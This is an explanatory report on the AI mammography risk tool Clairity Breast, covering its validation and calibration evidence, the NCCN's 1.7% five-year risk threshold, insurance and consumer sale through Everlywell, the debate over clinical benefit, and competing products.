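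Supporters have described the product more generously. Sweet (2025) wrote in *5 Takeaways from BCRF’s Webinar on AI and Breast Cancer Risk*, an article for the Breast Cancer Research Foundation, that the scores predict who is most likely to develop the disease "regardless of race, age, or background". Lehman told AuntMinnie that the company was making sure its training data represented the diversity of the patients. They have a point, since traditional models tend to do worse in Black women, and an AUC of 0.67 with all cancers included may well be an improvement for them. But the pivotal study does not support the stronger claim of equal performance.

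### How much the score varies

Clairity simulated repeat mammograms using images from 1,046 patients at three US institutions. It applied ten randomly chosen variations to each of the 102 test examinations, producing 1,020 altered versions.

The intraclass correlation was 98%, meaning that 98% of the variation in scores came from differences between women rather than between repeat images of the same woman. The median change in risk was 0.2 percentage points and the mean was 0.8, so a few scores must have moved a lot. The average coefficient of variation, the typical spread of a woman's scores relative to their mean, was 17.5%. For a woman with a true score of 3%, that is a spread of about half a percentage point in each direction, so chance could put her on either side of a 3% threshold.

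A second test measured how much the predicted risk depends on which image the software uses, since technicians sometimes take more than one usable image of the same view. When Clairity substituted another valid image from the same examination, the intraclass correlation was between 0.83 and 0.92, depending on the view, above the required 0.75. The predicted risk changed by an average of 0.43 percentage points. The software is therefore stable enough to sort women into broad risk groups, but a difference between 2.8% and 3.2% means very little.

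### Later studies of Clairity Breast

Most of the newer evidence comes from the Radiological Society of North America's annual meeting in late 2025. The largest study there with published figures compared Clairity Breast with breast density. Christiane Kuhl of University Hospital RWTH Aachen presented it, and Lehman was the senior author. The team ran the software on 236,422 mammograms from five US sites and 8,810 from one European site, all taken between 2011 and 2017.

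Women with scores above 3% had a five-year cancer incidence of 5.9%, compared with 1.3% for those below 1.7%, RSNA reported. Incidence differed much less by breast density, at 3.2% for dense breasts and 2.7% for the rest. Allegretto (2025), in *Image-only AI model improves breast cancer risk assessment*, reported that cancers appeared in women with high scores at 4.49 times the rate in women with average scores. Adjusting for density barely changed this hazard ratio, to 4.47, which is good evidence that the software does more than measure density.

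It is weaker evidence of how well the software predicts future cancer. Density is an easy benchmark to beat, and comparing the top and bottom of three risk groups will show a wider gap than comparing two groups. The 5.9% also probably includes current cancers. In the pivotal study, the average observed risk in the three highest tenths was about 6.1% when current cancers were counted and 4.6% when they were excluded.

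A second study tested calibration and discrimination on more than 120,000 mammograms from ten US health systems. Clairity (2025) announced an AUC of 0.72 and described the scores as precisely calibrated. The announcement gives no separate AUC without current cancers, so the 0.72 is best compared with the pivotal study's 0.70, not its 0.66. It also gives no calibration figures, so readers can't tell whether the scores again overestimated risk in the top tenth.

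Three more presentations covered other uses of the score. One reported that the software predicts ductal carcinoma in situ, an early cancer confined to the milk ducts, as well as invasive cancer. Another reported that it can find women under 50 whose risk is as high as that of older women. In the third, Clairity described the software as flagging current and missed cancers as well as future ones, and suggested using it for "real-time triage". That fits the pivotal results, since the software evidently responds to existing tumours, but the order from FDA (2025) rules out using it for triage.

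The studies may also have tested different versions of the software. Published figures for the size of the training set differ. The FDA's table adds up to about 366,000 examinations, RSNA and AuntMinnie reported higher numbers, and Innolitics gives 485,746 in its summary of the device. Sweet's figure of more than 2 million mammograms probably counts the four images in each examination separately. Clairity may have retrained the software between studies, or only some of the counts may include data used for tuning. Which explanation is correct doesn't affect the pivotal results, because the test sites were separate from the training sites, but it does affect how far the later studies can confirm them.

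Lehman's June 2026 study of how risk scores change over time used Mirai, as AuntMinnie's *AI risk scores increase over time in women who develop breast cancer* confirmed, so it is not part of the validation evidence for Clairity Breast. RSNA's *Changes in AI Mammogram Risk Scores over Time Help Predict Future Breast Cancer* (2026) called the software only a "validated, open-source" model and also mentioned an FDA-approved model in clinical use, so a reader could easily think the two were the same product.

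The study's main result was that the median Mirai score rose among women who developed cancer, from 2.1 five to six years before the last mammogram to 6.6 at the last one, while it stayed near 2 in the other women. The median for women who developed cancer was still 3.2 one to two years before the last mammogram, according to AuntMinnie's *Mirai shows changes over time for breast cancer prediction* (2025), so most of the rise came after that. The last mammogram was within a year of diagnosis, and screening found 83% of the cancers, so much of this late rise probably reflects tumours that were already visible.

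## Hospital use, guidelines and consumer sale, June 2025 to December 2026

The first patient received a Clairity Breast score almost nine months after the FDA authorized the product. In that time Clairity signed up partners, raised money and changed its chief executive.

### From authorization to the first patient

In October 2025 the company announced its first hospital partner, Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, according to the Breast Cancer Research Foundation. An agreement with the genetic testing company Myriad Genetics and the software company MagView followed on 25 November. MagView (2025) described the aim as finding more high-risk women without extra administrative work. Myriad's test looks for inherited mutations and uses the Tyrer-Cuzick model and a polygenic score, which adds up the small effects of many common gene variants. Clairity Breast and Myriad's test may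 each identify high-risk women the other misses, because a woman with a dangerous mutation may have an unremarkable mammogram and most women who get breast cancer have no such mutation.

Jeffrey Luber was still Clairity's chief executive on 6 June 2025, according to HealthDay's *FDA Authorizes First AI Platform for Breast Cancer Prediction*. Lehman held the post by 23 February 2026. AuntMinnie's *Clairity founder Connie Lehman to become CEO* reports that Joe Kiani became chairman of the board at the same time, and that the company had already closed a $43 million funding round to pay for development and sales.

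Beth Israel began offering the score on 20 February 2026, according to Axios' *Beth Israel starts using AI-driven tool to spot breast cancer risk* (2026). Three days later, Imaging Technology News (2026) reported that a first patient had received one. AuntMinnie's *First Clairity Breast cancer risk score given at BIDMC* reported that patients could ask for the score when they came to the hospital's Chestnut Hill site for a routine mammogram.

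Two more launches were due in 2026, according to *A Revolution in Breast Cancer Prevention Is Underway* (Zapp, 2026), an article for the Breast Cancer Research Foundation. Invision Sally Jobe, a group of imaging centres in Colorado, was to start in late spring, and Emory Healthcare in Atlanta in the summer. Emory's Midtown hospital had supplied 38% of the examinations in Clairity's pivotal study. The Colorado service was evidently running by August, when a woman who later commented on a New York Times article got her score there. She wrote that the score made her anxious about a mammogram she would otherwise have felt good about.

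### What the NCCN changed

The NCCN changed its breast screening guideline in March 2026, and Clairity publicized the change on 14 April. From age 35, women with a five-year risk above 1.7% should "consider" breast MRI in addition to annual mammography, according to The ASCO Post's *Changes in AI Mammogram Risk Scores Over Time*. Most other accounts give the threshold as 1.7% or more. The risk can be estimated with either the Gail model or an AI analysis of the mammogram, according to DenseBreast-info's *Mammography AI Screening Tools Comparative Tables*. A clinic can therefore follow the guideline without buying the AI score.

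"Consider" is weaker than the guideline's language for women with a lifetime risk of at least 20% to 25%, for whom it recommends MRI. Some accounts did not make this distinction clear. Clairity (2026) wrote of "recommendations for supplemental imaging", and PhillyVoice's *New AI tool that predicts 5-year breast cancer risk should be available* (2026) said that the guideline recommends AI assessment for women at 35. The guideline calls for a discussion of preventive drugs and lifestyle changes, according to Targeted Oncology's *NCCN Updates Breast Cancer Guidelines to Include AI-Based Risk Assessment* (2026). It does not tell doctors to prescribe anything based on a score.

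Most women would need an additional mammogram to get a score at 35, because the US Preventive Services Task Force, the federal panel on preventive care, recommends that women at average risk start mammograms at 40. The software's calibration is also doubtful for women under 50.

The 1.7% threshold is much older than Clairity's software, although the company's announcement described it as new. It goes back to research on preventive drugs, including the Breast Cancer Prevention Trial, which in the 1990s tested tamoxifen in women aged 35 to 59 whose five-year Gail risk was at least 1.66%, and in women of 60 or over whatever their score. In June 2025, *Validation of a Dynamic Risk Prediction Model Incorporating Prior Mammograms* (Jiang, Bennett and Colditz, 2025) already called 1.7% the NCCN's cut-off for high risk. In 2026, reaching the threshold began to lead to a conversation about MRI, and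 an AI score became one way to reach it.

### How many women reach 1.7%

A threshold chosen for a drug trial fits MRI badly, because five-year risk rises with age. Most women over about 58 exceed 1.7% on age alone, according to DenseBreast-info's *New NCCN Guidelines Add 5-Year Risk to Breast Screening*. Lifetime risk falls with age, since an older woman has fewer years left in which to develop cancer. The same article gives the five-year Gail risk that corresponds to a 20% lifetime risk at each age, calculated by Graham Colditz and colleagues from US cancer statistics:

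| Age | Five-year risk equivalent to a 20% lifetime risk |
|---|---|
| 40 to 44 | 1.34% |
| 45 to 49 | 2.05% |
| 50 to 54 | 2.64% |
| 55 to 59 | 3.3% |
| 60 to 64 | 4.65% |
| 65 to 69 | 6.93% |
| 70 to 74 | 10.85% |

The new threshold excludes a woman of 42 with a five-year risk of 1.5%, although her lifetime risk probably exceeds 20%, and includes a woman of 67 with a five-year risk of 2%, although she is far below the older standard. DenseBreast-info would prefer a threshold of about 3% for women under 60 and a higher one for older women. Imaging companies back the organization, according to *HHS breast cancer screening plan* (Gounder, 2026). Its warning that the cut-off would send too many women to MRI is more credible because it runs against those companies' interests.

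By Clairity's own data, too, many women would be told to consider an MRI. In the pivotal study, between 60% and 65% of examinations without a current cancer scored 1.7% or more. A clinic that screens 10,000 women without a current cancer could expect to tell more than 6,000 of them to consider an MRI. A Clairity analysis of more than 30,000 mammograms, reported by the Breast Cancer Research Foundation, put 37% of women in their forties at intermediate risk and 16% at high risk. If the analysis used the company's usual bands, in which intermediate risk starts at 1.7% and high risk at 3%, just over half of women in this age group would be told to consider an MRI.

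Other software can put a very different share of women above the same risk threshold. Jiang and colleagues applied the 1.7% threshold to their own model's scores for 206,929 women in British Columbia, and 22.5% reached it. Only 9.0% reached 3%, compared with about 30% in Clairity's study. The populations differ, so the gap is not all due to the software, but a clinic's demand for MRI may depend heavily on which product it buys.

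US medical bodies also disagree about the threshold and extra imaging. The American Society of Clinical Oncology and the Preventive Services Task Force treat a 3% risk as elevated. In April 2026 the American College of Physicians advised against additional MRI or ultrasound for average-risk women with dense breasts, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *Key Insights on Mammography Research, Breast MRI Studies and Breast Cancer Screening* (2026). The American College of Radiology and the Society of Breast Imaging criticized that guidance, mainly because it also recommended mammograms only every two years. A doctor whose patient has dense breasts and a score of 2% can therefore find support for ordering an MRI or for not ordering one, depending on whether 2% counts as average.

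### Who pays

When Beth Israel launched the score, no insurer covered it. Lehman told Axios that it cost a couple of hundred dollars and that the company was seeking coverage from Medicare, the federal programme for older people, and other insurers. Buyers were still paying for it themselves in October 2026.

A billing code for image-based breast cancer risk assessment takes effect on 1 January 2027. It is a Category III code, a temporary type that the American Medical Association uses for new technologies. According to Imaging Technology News, the code is meant to track use and gather evidence for later payment decisions, so it does not oblige insurers to pay.

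The follow-up can cost far more than the score. DenseBreast-info warns that insurers typically cover an MRI that a report "recommends" but may refuse one that it asks the patient to "consider". Medicare need not cover screening MRI at all. AJMC's *AI in Breast Cancer Care Outpaces Coverage and Guidelines* (2026) reports that most private health plans have had to pay in full for recommended follow-up breast imaging since January 2026. This requirement probably does not help a woman with a normal mammogram and a score of 2%, because the NCCN has not recommended an MRI for her. Gounder found that what patients owe for the next test depends on their plan, their state and whether they have Medicare.

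### The sale through Everlywell

In October 2026 Everlywell, an online health company, began offering the score to consumers for $249. *Even if AI can improve breast cancer risk prediction* (Schwitzer, 2026) quotes a description of the offer by Kenny Lin, a family doctor. The buyer needs a screening mammogram from the past 12 months but no doctor's order. The software places her at average risk (below 1.7%), intermediate risk (1.7% to 3%) or high risk (above 3%), and Everlywell tells her to take the report to her primary care clinician.

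The federal rule on prescription devices such as Clairity Breast requires a licensed practitioner to order them, but that practitioner need not be the patient's own doctor. For Everlywell's laboratory tests, a clinician from a partner network reviews each request and orders the test if it is appropriate, according to the company's *Early detection matters*. Everlywell probably handles Clairity Breast the same way, although those terms cover laboratory tests and do not mention the software. "No doctor's order" would then mean that the buyer does not have to get the order herself.

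A score means something different when a woman buys it months after her mammogram. It covers the five years from the date of the mammogram, so if the mammogram was taken 11 months ago, only four years and one month remain. She has usually also had the radiologist's result. If that was normal, a high score probably overstates her risk, as the highest scores did in the pivotal study.

Selling the test to consumers also shifts work to people who did not order it. DenseBreast-info points out that hospitals may have no consistent policy on using these scores to recommend MRI. A primary care doctor may see a patient with a 2% score when there is no agreed next step and insurance may not pay for one.

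### The dispute over benefit

Lin's main objection is that nobody has shown that more accurate risk prediction improves patients' health. In trials that selected women by traditional risk assessment, tamoxifen and raloxifene, another preventive drug, reduced diagnoses of breast cancer but not deaths from it. Exercise, a better diet and less alcohol also lower risk, but it is unclear whether a high score would persuade women to change their habits. Without evidence that AI scores improve health, Lin argues, they may only add to the cost of care.

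Two specialists described possible harms in the New York Times, as quoted by Schwitzer. H. Gilbert Welch of Brigham and Women's Hospital said that extra screening leads to more biopsies and finds slow-growing cancers that would never have threatened the patient's life. He thought a more useful test would identify the women likely to die of breast cancer. Debra Monticciolo, who chairs the American College of Radiology's breast screening group, was more worried that women with low scores would skip mammograms. Her concern is well founded, since an estimated one in six later cancers in the pivotal study followed a score below 1.7%.

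Lehman's reply compares risk scores with cholesterol and blood pressure, which doctors measure in healthy people and treat when high, before disease develops. Lehman told The ASCO Post that a risk score that changes over time could make the same approach possible for breast cancer. Doctors treat high cholesterol and blood pressure because randomized trials found that treatment prevents heart attacks, strokes and deaths, but no comparable trial has tested treating women because of a high image-based score.

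A stronger reply is that some women are offered no extra care because they have no strong family history or known mutation. MRI could help them, since it finds tumours that mammograms miss. In the Dutch DENSE trial, adding MRI for women with extremely dense breasts cut interval cancers, those found between screening rounds, by about half, according to *Fragmented ownership and multilevel barriers to breast MRI screening among high-risk women*. If an image-based score can find women who benefit as much, waiting for mortality data would leave some of them with later diagnoses. Robert Smith of the American Cancer Society cautiously supported the approach in Clairity's April announcement, saying it would "hopefully" lead to more precise assessment.

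Several trials bear on that argument, and none of them uses Clairity Breast:

| Trial | How it selects women | What they receive | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| WISDOM, United States | A questionnaire-based risk calculator and genetic tests | Screening matched to risk, with MRI for the highest-risk group | Non-inferior to annual mammography |
| ScreenTrustMRI, Sweden | The average of three AI scores; the top 6.9% were eligible | An invitation to MRI | 64 cancers per 1,000 MRI examinations |
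| MIRAI-MRI | Mirai and Tyrer-Cuzick | Screening MRI | Still running in April 2026 |
| Planned trial at Siteman Cancer Center, St. Louis | Prognosia Breast, a rival AI tool | Referral to breast specialists | None yet |

WISDOM is the best test of risk-based screening. It randomly assigned more than 28,000 women to annual mammography or to a schedule based on their five-year risk, according to Awesome Capital's *Risk Based Breast Cancer Screening* (2026). The risk-based schedule was "non-inferior", meaning that it was not worse by more than a margin fixed in advance, so the result supports tailoring but does not show that it saves lives. The trial also reserved its most intensive schedule, with a mammogram or an MRI every six months, for women with a high-risk mutation or a risk of 6% or more, which is far above the NCCN's 1.7% threshold.

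ScreenTrustMRI comes closest to testing what Clairity proposes. Of 663 women invited, 559 had an MRI, and the scans found almost four times as many cancers per examination as those in DENSE, according to DenseBreast-info. This is good evidence that AI can direct scarce MRI appointments to women who need them. But the researchers designed the combined score to pick up signs of existing or hidden cancer as well as future risk, and a high detection rate does not resolve Welch's concern about harmless cancers. The trial also scanned only women with scores in the top 6.9%. The NCCN threshold, applied to Clairity Breast, covers about nine times that share, so each scan would almost certainly be much less likely to find cancer.

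A Targeted Oncology article about Clairity Breast presented the MIRAI-MRI trial as part of the evidence being gathered for "these AI models". The trial uses Mirai, so its results will be relevant to Clairity Breast only if the two programs select similar women, and nobody has published a comparison of the women they select.

The evidence is therefore stronger for offering MRI to a small group of women with very high scores than for using the NCCN's threshold, and it is weakest for using low scores to reduce care. Elizabeth Mittendorf, chief of breast surgery at Beth Israel, has suggested longer gaps between mammograms for women at lower risk, according to CancerNetwork's *AI Driven Risk Assessment Is Transforming Breast Cancer Screening*. WISDOM makes that idea reasonable to study, but it used a different score. When Clairity announced the NCCN change, it said that the framework could influence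 practice "if validated in future studies".

### Rivals and the 2D restriction

Clairity Breast had no US competitor until 24 November 2026, when DeepHealth, a subsidiary of the imaging company RadNet, announced 510(k) clearance for Mammo Risk. Mammo Risk estimates risk over three, four and five years. It analyzes tomosynthesis images, alone or with 2D images, from several manufacturers' machines.

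Clairity Breast was probably the predicate that Mammo Risk needed for clearance. Innolitics' *SEZ · Radiological Software Device To Predict Future Breast Cancer Risk* listed Clairity Breast as the only device of its type before DeepHealth's announcement. The link is inferred, since neither Imaging Technology News nor Hall (2026), in *Mammography News*, names the predicate.

Support for 3D images matters because Clairity Breast can read only true 2D mammograms, while the American Society of Breast Surgeons (2026) prefers 3D for women at average risk. More than 90% of US facilities have 3D equipment, but the problem affects somewhat fewer because some also take a true 2D image at the same visit. Others use synthetic 2D images to spare the patient a second dose of radiation, and they would have to go back to giving that dose to offer the score. A woman who buys the score through Everlywell may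 not know which kind of image her clinic took.

A third product, Prognosia Breast, comes from Washington University in St. Louis, where researchers Graham Colditz and Shu Jiang founded Prognosia in 2024. The software uses the mammogram and the woman's age, and works with 2D and 3D images. The FDA has given it Breakthrough Device status, according to WashU's *AI-based breast cancer risk technology receives FDA Breakthrough Device designation*. That status speeds up the review but does not permit sale. Colditz, who also led the calculation of age-specific thresholds above, has a commercial interest in the debate, although the calculation uses national statistics, not his software.

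The group's most promising result came from adding earlier mammograms. In British Columbia, the model's five-year AUC was 0.71 with one examination and 0.78 when it also used images from up to four previous years. Jiang and colleagues excluded cancers diagnosed in the first six months, so the fairest comparison is with Clairity Breast's AUC of 0.66, which excludes current cancers. But the populations and exclusions differ, and no study has run both programs on the same women. The Breakthrough status covers only the version that uses a single examination, not the one with an AUC of 0.78.

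Lehman told Axios she wanted every woman who has a screening mammogram to be able to receive a Clairity Breast score. That would require a version for 3D images, which would probably need its own 510(k) clearance. Neither the company's April 2026 announcement nor AuntMinnie's report on the $43 million round mentions one.
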